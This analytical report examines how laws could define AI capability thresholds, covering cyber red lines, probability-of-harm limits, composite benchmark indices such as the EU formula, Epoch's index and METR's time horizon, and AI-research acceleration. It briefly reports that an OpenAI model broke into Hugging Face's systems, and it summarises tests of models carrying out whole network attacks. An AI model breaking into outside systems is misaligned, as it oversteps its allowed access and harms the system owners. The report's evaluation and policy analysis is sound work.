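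The UK government's AI Security Institute provided evidence about whole attacks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes tests on a simulated company network with stronger defenses than the institute's earlier test networks and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute judged the results to support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both Astra models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) links the results specifically to the condition about whole attacks.

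Twelve successes in 12 runs give a 95% Wilson interval of 76% to 100% for the model's true success rate on this network. But OpenAI's condition refers to "hardened targets" in general, and repeated runs against one network can't show how the model would do on others.

People could also dispute whether the network was hardened enough to count. It followed many standard security practices, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. But no security team was watching for intruders, the network was smaller than most companies' networks, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended. Thesis9 notes that the test therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection or do real damage on a live network. The institute regards the result as a minimum, since models might do better with better tools or more effort.

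The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so the results don't show what the public can do with them. That was the right choice for this rating. OpenAI's framework calls for testing versions that almost never refuse, because the threshold concerns what the model can do, and safeguards are part of the response to crossing it.

Two organizations with different tests reached the same verdict on the same models, which supports the view that experts can agree on a red line. But the case was fairly easy because the models succeeded every time. A model that succeeded in five runs out of 12 would have been a harder test of the wording. The institute also knew OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6 Astra before it published its own, so the two judgments weren't fully independent.

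### Who decides what the words mean?

The main objection to verbal lines is that they leave the decision to the developer, which profits from releasing the model. OpenAI wrote the threshold, chose the tests, interpreted the results and judged whether its safeguards were good enough. It could also revise the text, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18, between the provisional and final verdicts on Astra, that the company was rewriting the framework.

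OpenAI also had discretion over what to do once a model crossed the threshold. The 2025 framework required it to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI paused only those internal uses of Astra that didn't yet meet its new security requirements. It had already paused some training for two weeks because another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI could argue that it complied, since it set requirements and stopped whatever didn't meet them. A critic could argue that some work on Astra continued while OpenAI was still strengthening and testing the safeguards. A regulator that adopted the same wording would need to define "halt" as carefully as "Critical".

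The framework also allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and judge for itself that the change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk.

Expert judgment can catch dangers that a fixed test misses. Astra scored 100% on a public test of cyber skill, so the test could no longer show how capable the model was, and OpenAI worried that some answers had leaked into the training data. OpenAI built a newer test and had experts examine the model's work on well-defended software. A law that named the old test would not have required these further checks. Judgment can also prevent false positives, since Hong and colleagues' trial gives experts reason to doubt that a model with a high score on a biology test would help a beginner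 much.

This is a good argument for using experts, but it doesn't show that they should work for the developer. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, compare three ways to assign models to risk tiers. Developers can assign tiers quickly, but nobody independent checks the result. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carries authority but is slow and crude. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that certifies each decision against published tests. They would also let that body place a model in the next tier up until its developer supplies evidence that it is safe, so a developer would gain nothing by testing too little.

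An independent body could also measure whether its experts agree. Suppose two panels separately judge the same 50 models, and each finds that 10% have crossed a line. If the panels chose at random, they would still agree 82% of the time, because both would usually answer "no" (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

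If the panels agree on 90% of the models, κ is 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. A κ this low would suggest that the wording needs work, even though 90% agreement sounds high. The Frontier Model Forum's 2025 brief listed as an open question how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold.

### Red lines stated as a probability of harm

A law could avoid words such as "meaningful" by setting a maximum probability of harm. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung consider direct risk estimates the best guide in principle but very unreliable in practice. They therefore recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, use that limit to help set its capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds when it makes decisions.

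An invented example shows how this could put a number on "meaningful". Suppose a government accepts at most a 1-in-1,000 chance per year that a model causes a biological attack that would not otherwise have happened. Suppose also that 20 novices a year seriously try, and that each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of success without AI. For small probabilities, the added risk is roughly

number of attempts × (chance of success with the model − chance without it).

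The model may therefore add at most 0.001 ÷ 20, or 5 in 100,000, to each attempt's chance of success. That would raise the chance from 1 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000, so the red line would be a sixfold increase. If 200 people try each year, the allowed addition is ten times smaller and the red line falls to a 1.5-fold increase.

Hong and colleagues' upper limit of 2.62 is well below sixfold but above 1.5-fold. If their laboratory tasks were a fair guide to real attacks, which is a large assumption, the same trial would clear the models under a sixfold threshold but be inconclusive under a 1.5-fold one. The decision would depend on how many people try to make biological weapons, which a test of the model can't measure.

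The calculation also accounts for how people will use a system after release, which the Frontier Model Forum warns that capability thresholds alone may miss. If a developer's monitoring stops 90% of the 200 attempts, 20 remain and the sixfold limit applies again. If the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, it can't monitor the attempts, so the stricter limit still applies.

Some companies instead define the outcome they want to prevent and the scenarios that could lead to it. The Forum cites Meta's framework as an example, in which testers ask whether the model could "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios. This is easier than estimating a probability, but "uniquely" is a very demanding condition. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can argue that the other's model would have been enough to enable the scenario.

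A probability limit is easy to state, and a legislature could debate whether 1 in 1,000 is too high, but the limit is much harder to check because the result depends on guesses about rare events. Under the compromise Koessler and colleagues recommend, officials could publish those guesses with the capability line derived from them. A critic who thinks 200 people a year would try, rather than 20, could then recalculate the line without running another laboratory trial.

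## How does a composite index turn many tests into one number?

A composite index combines several test scores into one number. It therefore depends less on any single test than a pass-rate rule does, and less on how experts read one sentence than a red line does. A law could then cover any model that scores at least as high as a chosen reference model. The main examples are a formula that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed to the European Commission, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

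### A formula for the EU

To identify models with the AI Act's high-impact capabilities, Hobbhahn and colleagues started with the 33 models and four tests described earlier.

They first standardized each test's scores by subtracting the test's average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread. On any test, a standardized score of 1 means that a model scored one standard deviation above the average.

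They then used principal component analysis (PCA). With only two tests, each model would be a dot on a flat chart. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, so the dots would form a long, sloping cloud. PCA finds the long axis of this cloud, which is the direction in which the models differ most. It works the same way with four tests. A model's position along the axis is its score on the first principal component, which Hobbhahn and colleagues interpret as general capability:

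index = sum over the tests of a × (x − m) ÷ s.

Here x is the model's score on a test, m and s are that test's average and standard deviation, and a measures how strongly the axis leans toward that test. Because a, m and s are the same for every model, the calculation simplifies to a weighted sum:

index = 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 2.30 × MATH-level-5 + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25.

The scores go in as fractions between 0 and 1. The table works out the index for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

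| Test | Weight | GPT-4o's score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.44 |
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.91 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.09 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.79 |
| Constant | | | −5.25 |
| Index | | | 0.98 |

With unrounded weights, GPT-4o's index is 0.99, which would be the threshold if a regulator chose that model as its reference. Qwen2.5-72B has an index of 1.11 and Llama 3.1 405B has 0.52, so this rule would cover Qwen and exempt Llama, the opposite of what the EU's compute threshold does.

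GPQA-diamond has the largest weight in the formula, but it isn't much more important than the other tests. Its scores vary less, with a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points compared with about 24 for HumanEval, so each point gets more weight. After standardization, each of the four tests has between 23% and 26% of the total weight. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore also offer a simplified version that is close to a plain average.

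The proposal specifies many settings that a simple pass-rate rule leaves open. Each model would reason step by step, get no worked examples and run at a temperature of 1, and three of the four scores would be averages over three runs. The proposal calls for tests that are public, cover general abilities and cost no more than about $1,000 to run. It also includes two tests of agents that are not in the worked formula. The cheaper tests would be run first to screen out clearly weak models.

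### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The EU formula needs a score from every model on every test, and Hobbhahn and colleagues had to fill a few gaps in their table with statistical estimates. The Epoch Capabilities Index can compare models that took different tests. It uses item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI gives the central equation as

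expected score = σ(α(C − D)) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

C is the model's ability and D is the test's difficulty, both on the same scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The slope, α, controls how quickly the expected score rises as ability increases. Two tests, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes.

| Model's ability | Expected score on WeirdML (slope 0.08) | Expected score on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
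|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

ARC-AGI is better than WeirdML at separating models near its own difficulty, but it is useful over a narrower range of ability. A model needs about 13 more points of ability to raise its score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, and about 35 more on WeirdML.

The method can compare models that share no test. Suppose an old model took only an easy test and scored 50%, and a new model took only a hard test and also scored 50%. A third model took both, scoring 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 0.1, the third model's ability is 10 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 20 points harder than the easy one, and the new model is 20 points more able than the old one. The equation also predicts that the old model would score about 12% on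 the hard test.

A computer estimates every ability, difficulty and slope together by searching for the values that best reproduce the known scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the index, did this for 179 models and 38 tests. It used 1,324 scores, which covered less than a fifth of the possible model-test pairs. The current version of the index also calculates a 90% interval for each model's ability and leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

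The equation would work equally well if every ability and difficulty were 50 points higher, so someone has to choose the scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A law that covered models scoring 150 or more would in effect use GPT-5 as its reference model. Because Epoch AI refits the whole statistical model when new results arrive, an AI model's index can also shift slightly even if nobody has changed or retested it.

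### METR's time horizon

METR expresses a model's ability in hours. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task on which METR expects it to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert would take, not the time the model takes.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which mainly involve software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks, it uses estimates. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve of the form

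chance of success = σ(β(log H − log t)),

where t is the human time, H is the horizon and β is the steepness. This is Epoch AI's equation with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. METR measures difficulty by timing people, whereas Epoch AI infers it from the models' scores.

METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that METR added in May 2026. If a law set its threshold at eight hours, METR's data would clearly put Mythos Preview above it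 but leave Opus 4.6 in doubt.

These intervals are wide because METR had few long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or more, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR updated the time horizon in November 2026, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues still warn in their report on that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

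A few tasks or a different curve can change the result considerably. According to *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the method, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks lasting one to two hours. Its horizon was only 59 minutes because it solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, which lowered the whole curve. In a note on its own methods, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%.

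The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Their doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single horizon value, but an eight-hour threshold would depend on such values.

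The time horizon is easy to misread, even though it is measured in familiar hours. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do everything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks come from a few technical fields and have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR also compares its human experts to new hires or freelancers, who would need longer than someone who already knows the project. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 always succeeded on a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

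Horizons can also be much shorter for a company's everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from Epoch's index with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their internal work. For 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

### What combining tests adds

Combining tests reduces random error. If four tests have independent standard errors of 4 percentage points each, their average has a standard error of 2 points. The EU formula reduces error similarly. For GPT-4o's score on one run of GPQA-diamond, the standard error is about 23% of the standard deviation between models. For the four-test index, it is about 8%, or 0.13 in the index's units.

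This still leaves close cases undecided. Mistral Large has an index of 0.94, only 0.05 below GPT-4o, and three or four more correct answers on GPQA-diamond would close the gap. As with a single pass rate, the law would need a rule for scores that are too close to separate.

An index also limits the effect of one odd result. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' table, Llama 2 7B scored 73.3% on competition mathematics, slightly more than OpenAI's o1-preview. That figure is almost certainly wrong, because Llama 2 7B is a small model from 2023 that scored only 8.3% on MMLU-Pro. It may be one of the estimates that filled gaps in the table. The model ranked 28th of 33 on the index, but a law that used the mathematics test alone would have treated it as one of the most capable.

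The protection is only partial because a weighted sum doesn't limit how far one score can move it. If a software fault gave GPT-4o a zero on HumanEval, its index would fall from 0.99 to about −0.8 and its rank from ninth to 24th.

Combining tests can also make a measure last longer. Once all the leading models do well on an old test, Epoch AI can add a harder one and use models that took both to connect the new scores to the old. The EU formula uses a fixed list of four tests, so no model can score above 4.90, the result of perfect scores on all of them. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought that by May 2025 HumanEval might already have stopped separating the leading models. They recommend replacing a test once the three best models score within one percentage point of the maximum, and reviewing the list every six months.

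Epoch's scale has no maximum, but it still needs hard tests to tell strong models apart. On ARC-AGI, the equation predicts a score of about 98% for a model with an ability of 165 and about 99% for one with 170, a difference that random error could easily hide. Ho and colleagues also think their method overestimates the difficulty of new tests, because few models do well on them at first.

### When every test fails together

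DeepSeek-R1 kept running out of tokens, which lowered its scores on all four tests. It ranked 31st of the 33 models in the EU study, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it is based on, ranked fifth.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 76.3% | 49.9% |
| GPQA-diamond | 55.1% | 7.1% |
| MATH-level-5 | 66.2% | 26.5% |
| HumanEval | 88.4% | 22.6% |
| Index | 1.83 | −2.66 |

Averaging can't remove an error that affects every test in the same direction. A limit on the length of its answers would have exempted DeepSeek-R1 from a law that used this index. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that their table may contain other such cases.

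A regulator could catch many such failures by investigating any multiple-choice score below random guessing, which is 25% on GPQA-diamond and 10% on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question. Five of the 33 models, including the three ranked lowest, scored below that level on at least one of these tests.

These failures probably also affected the formula. The three lowest-ranked models account for about 38% of the variation in the index. PCA finds the direction in which models differ most, and here that direction partly reflects whether a model answered in the required way. Hobbhahn and colleagues found that removing a few models at random hardly changed the ranking, but a working index would still need cleaner data.

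### What one number leaves out

The first principal component explains 69% of the variance in the standardized scores, and the index leaves out the other 31%. If the four tests were uncorrelated, the component would explain about 25%, and if they ranked and spaced the models identically, it would explain 100%. If every pair of tests had the same correlation r, the share would be (1 + 3r) ÷ 4, so 69% corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.59.

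Some of those differences are real specialties. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number can't fully describe a model's abilities, but use one for simplicity. Claude models did better than their index predicted on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

An average can hide a high score on one test, which is a serious weakness if the law is about a particular danger. Suppose an index averages five tests, one of them on hacking. A specialist model scores 90% on hacking and 30% on each of the others, for an average of 42%. A general model scores 55% on all five. A threshold of 50% would cover the general model but miss the specialist, even though the specialist is much better at hacking.

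Epoch AI acknowledges that highly specialized models may score low on its general index, and it publishes separate indices for some fields. Its cyber index combines about fifteen tests, which mostly measure how well a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. Based on this evidence, Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in that skill.

A general index suits the AI Act better than it would suit a law about weapons, because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparing models' general ability. But the Act's extra duties apply to models with systemic risk, and Hobbhahn and colleagues leave open whether their method is suitable for deciding which models those are.

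An index also can't measure skills that its tests leave out. Most tests have answers that a computer can check, and models may be much weaker at work that requires judgment. In one task in METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

### How big is a point?

Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size the way the Celsius scale does. A higher score usually means a more capable model, but the gap between two scores may not show how much more capable it is.

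METR's time horizon illustrates the problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

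Unequal units matter little for a threshold set at a reference model's score. Stretching part of the scale would change the distance between a new model and GPT-4o, but not which one scores higher. Unequal units matter much more for a rule about the speed of progress, because it compares the sizes of gains at different points on the scale.

### Anthropic's index and AI research

Anthropic has used an index in this second way. Its safety framework includes a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which no single test measures directly. In a February 2026 risk report, the company relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the report and found the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

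In April, Anthropic (2026) introduced its own version of Epoch AI's index in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's tests and risks. According to the *Epoch AI* page in a set of online notes on the card, this version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of tests, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few scores link the two datasets, so Anthropic's values aren't comparable with Epoch AI's public ones.

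Anthropic compared the slope of the index's trend before and after a chosen date. Progress had sped up by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the date, according to *Section 2* of the notes. Anthropic still judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold for automated research, though it was less confident of this than for any earlier model, according to *Overview*, the notes' summary page. It attributed the faster progress to advances by human researchers.

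Since July, Anthropic's framework has used a numerical threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes two conditions. Progress must be at least twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI must be a plausible cause. The April estimates would have met or missed the first condition depending on the comparison date.

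METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided a newer estimate from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the result as progress at about twice the earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR also concluded that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

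The estimate also depends on which models the analyst includes and what shape of trend they fit. Mowshowitz notes that with only public models, one could argue that progress jumped once with Mythos Preview and otherwise continued at its old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models make that argument hard to maintain. But *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a single jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate also fitted the data quite well. That rate is lower than the slope of Anthropic's line.

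METR's interval runs from 1.3 to 3, so the outcome could depend on who has the burden of proof. An authority required to show that progress had at least doubled couldn't rule out a rate as low as 1.3, and Anthropic, if required to show that it hadn't, couldn't rule out a rate as high as 3.

Even a precise slope couldn't show whether the second condition was met, because faster progress could also come from more computing power or better ideas from people. METR based its view of the cause on other internal evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the information could help other AI developers. Outsiders therefore can't check METR's reasons for thinking that AI caused most of the acceleration. They also can't recompute the index, because most of its tests are internal.

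## How much accuracy is lost when the formula is simplified?

The index that Hobbhahn and colleagues proposed for the EU uses weights such as 3.27 and 1.98, which few legislators could explain to a voter. A plain average of the test scores would be much easier to explain and check. Research since the 1970s suggests that this change usually reduces accuracy only slightly, and the results for the 33 models in the EU study support that. Where the threshold is set, which tests are chosen and how low scores offset high ones all matter more than the weights.

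### Equal weights against fitted weights

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) compared several ways to combine measurements into one prediction. The usual method, regression, finds the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes also tried standardizing the measurements and weighting them equally. The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the outcome, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The regression figures come from tests on new cases.

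| Prediction | People | Measurements | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in psychiatric patients | 861 | 11 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades of Illinois graduate students | 90 | 10 | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights did better than regression for both groups of students but clearly worse for the patients, who were by far the largest group. With few cases, regression partly fits chance patterns in the data. Dawes suggests at least 15 to 20 cases per measurement, so an index of four tests would need at least 60 to 80 models. Fitting the regression would also require a list of which of those models were dangerous, and nobody has one. Dawes also recommends equal weights when such outcome data is missing, as long as experts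 know which measurements matter and in which direction.

Changing the weights often has little effect because the measurements overlap. Suppose one index counts test X twice and test Y once, and another counts Y twice and X once. If both tests are standardized and r is the correlation between them, the correlation between the two indices is

(4 + 5r) ÷ (5 + 4r).

This is 0.80 for unrelated tests. It rises to 0.94 if r is 0.59, the average correlation between tests in the EU index. It falls to 0.50 if r is −0.5, meaning that models that do well on one test tend to do badly on the other, and the choice of weights then matters a great deal.

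Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, worked out the expected loss for unrelated, standardized measurements whose correct weights lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. Giving them all a weight of 0.5 loses on average 1/48 of the outcome's variance per measurement, or about 6% for three measurements. (Wainer printed 1/96, but the calculation leaves out a factor of two.)

That range of weights assumes that every measurement matters and none dominates. If only one of four unrelated tests predicted danger, and predicted it perfectly, the equally weighted sum would have a correlation of only 0.5 with danger and explain a quarter of its variance.

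Dawes's evidence also concerns ranking more than classification. Critics objected that a correlation doesn't account for the consequences of putting someone in the wrong category. Dawes replied that most social choices involve picking the best from a set, as when a university fills a fixed number of places. A capability threshold instead requires a separate decision about each model, regardless of how many others are above the line.

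Equal weights can also help people who disagree about priorities. In 1974, Denver's police wanted a new type of bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. Policymakers couldn't agree on how to weigh stopping power, serious injury and danger to bystanders. According to Dawes, two researchers had ballistics experts rate the bullets on all three and weighted the ratings equally. The city council accepted the bullet chosen this way, which stopped attackers better than the old one and was less likely to cause injury. A legislature could likewise decide which abilities matter and leave experts to measure them.

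### Scores made of small whole numbers

Many professions use formulas that a person can add up by hand. CHADS2, a score for stroke risk, gives two points for an earlier stroke and one each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more. A total of 0 corresponds to a risk of 1.9%, and a total of 6 corresponds to a risk of 18.2%.

In *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, Ustun and Rudin (2016) tested simplified formulas with at most five inputs on six datasets. They compared equal weights with whole-number weights between −5 and 5 that a computer fitted to the data. AUC is the chance that a formula ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted risk and the observed rate.

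| Prediction | AUC, equal weights | AUC, optimized | Calibration error, equal weights | Calibration error, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.842 | 0.843 | 8.5% | 5.0% |
| Rearrest after prison | 0.698 | 0.699 | 21.8% | 2.4% |
| Poisonous mushroom | 0.969 | 0.989 | 19.9% | 1.8% |
| High income | 0.814 | 0.854 | 25.4% | 2.6% |
| New bank account after a sales call | 0.715 | 0.760 | 6.2% | 1.3% |
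| Spam email | 0.861 | 0.928 | 33.4% | 11.7% |

Equal weights ranked cases almost as well as the optimized scores in two of the six sets and moderately worse in the others, but the probabilities they gave were much less accurate. That inaccuracy would matter a lot for a law with a limit such as a 1-in-1,000 chance of harm, but little for a law that covers any model scoring at least as high as a reference model, because the second law uses only the ranking.

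The optimized formulas are as easy to add up as the equally weighted ones, so a regulator can get much of the accuracy back without making the rule harder to use. Careless rounding is riskier. For the sales calls, rounding each fitted weight to the nearest whole number made them all zero, so the formula gave every customer the same score.

In *Simple rules to guide expert classifications*, Jung, Concannon and colleagues (2020) measured the accuracy lost by rounding separately from the accuracy lost by using a simple formula. Across 21 datasets, they picked a few inputs, fitted weights by regression and rounded them to whole numbers between −3 and 3. Rounding lowered the average AUC by less than one percentage point. With five inputs, the rounded rules reached an AUC of 87%, about the same as regression with every available input. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and can capture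 more complex patterns, reached 92%. The five-point gap is a fair estimate of the accuracy lost by using a simple rule in these fields, but Jung and colleagues left out tasks that people couldn't plausibly learn from the same inputs, such as recognizing images from pixel values.

### The 33 models under a plain average

The EU study's fitted weights are nearly equal, at 23% to 26% each, but only for standardized scores. A plain average of the raw percentages gives more influence to tests on which models differ widely, so HumanEval's effective share rises to about 29% and GPQA-diamond's falls to about 19%. Recalculating from the published scores shows that this shift in weight makes almost no difference.

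| Model | Fitted index | Plain average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.34 | 66.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.11 | 64.7% |
| GPT-4o (the line) | 0.99 | 63.8% |
| Mistral Large | 0.94 | 63.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.80 | 61.9% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.74 | 60.9% |

The same nine models score at least as high as GPT-4o under both formulas. The top 20 are in the same order, and only four of the 528 pairs of models switch places, all below the top 20. Hobbhahn and colleagues expected a simplified version to lose very little, and they recommend it if the authority wants the simplest reasonable method.

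An even simpler rule gives nearly the same results as the full formula. To save money, the proposal would exempt any model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro, and then any that scores below 40% on GPQA-diamond or 45% on MATH-level-5. All nine models clear these three cutoffs, but so do Mistral Large and Nova Pro, so the cutoffs alone agree with the full formula on 31 of the 33 models. This is weaker evidence for simplifying the formula than the plain average provides, because the cutoffs are slightly below GPT-4o's own scores and may not work as well for later models.

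### Sampling error matters more than the weights

The number of questions in each test limits how precisely any formula can place a model. The table shows the standard error of each of GPT-4o's scores on a single run, multiplied by the test's weight in the fitted formula.

| Test | Questions | Standard error | Weight | Error in the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-diamond | 198 | 3.5 points | 3.27 | 0.115 |
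| HumanEval | 164 | 2.3 points | 1.98 | 0.046 |
| MATH-level-5 | 1,324 | 1.4 points | 2.30 | 0.032 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.4 points | 2.60 | 0.010 |
| All four | | | | 0.13 |

The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. GPQA-diamond accounts for about 80% of the variance because it has few questions and the largest weight.

GPT-4o and Mistral Large are only 0.05 apart. If a law set its threshold at GPT-4o's score and Mistral Large's true index were 0.94, Mistral Large would score at or above the threshold on about one in three new sets of questions. Replacing the four weights with their average would change the gap by only about 0.015. Qwen2.5-72B, GPT-4o-mini and Nova Pro are also within two standard errors of the threshold.

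A regulator that wants fewer errors should therefore focus on the tests. Averaging three runs on every test except MMLU-Pro, as the proposal recommends, would reduce the error to about 0.10 if the questions' difficulty varies evenly. Using four times as many science questions would reduce it to about 0.08, even with a single run.

### What a high rank correlation can hide

Hobbhahn and colleagues checked their index by changing the data and measuring how much the ranking changed. They used Kendall's tau, which is

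(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs.

A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical. The 33 models form 528 pairs, and tau also gives the number of pairs that switched places.

| Change | Kendall's tau | Pairs that switch |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 points on every score | 0.97 | 9 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 | 23 |
| Random noise of 10 points | 0.82 | 48 |
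| Removing one test | 0.91 to 0.93 | 18 to 23 |
| Removing two tests | 0.80 to 0.88 | 31 to 53 |
| Fitting the formula to only three models | 0.81 on average | About 49 |

(The study prints two values for 10 points of noise, 0.72 and 0.82. Only 0.82 corresponds to a whole number of pairs.)

They conclude that the method is robust enough for all practical purposes, though they call the analysis preliminary. They also describe all three levels of noise as large, but 2.5 points of noise on every test moves the index by about 0.13, which is no more than the sampling error of a single run.

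Tau is also a poor measure of errors near the threshold, because most pairs of models were unlikely to switch order. No plausible change would put Llama 2 13B, the lowest-ranked model, above o3-mini, the highest, yet that pair counts as much as any other. If only GPT-4o and Mistral Large switched places, tau would still be 0.996, but Mistral would have new legal duties. Adding 30 old, weak models to the table would probably raise tau without making decisions near the threshold more accurate.

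For a regulator, it is more useful to count the models that move from one side of the threshold to the other when the formula is simplified. The next table gives this count for the plain average, with GPT-4o's average as the threshold each time.

| Test removed | Models covered | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | |
| MMLU-Pro | 11 | Adds Mistral Large and GPT-4o-mini |
| GPQA-diamond | 10 | Adds Mistral Large |
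| MATH-level-5 | 7 | Drops Gemini 1.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-72B |
| HumanEval | 10 | Adds Mistral Large |

Removing the mathematics test exempts two of the nine covered models, and removing any other test adds at least one model to the covered group. Switching between fitted and equal weights changes no decisions, so the choice of tests has a larger effect.

### Which average, how high a line and how many passes

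*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), written for the European Commission's science service, examines the related question of whether a model counts as general-purpose, a lower bar than the one for systemic risk. It scores 15 models in four areas, including language and logical reasoning. A model's score in an area is the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time.

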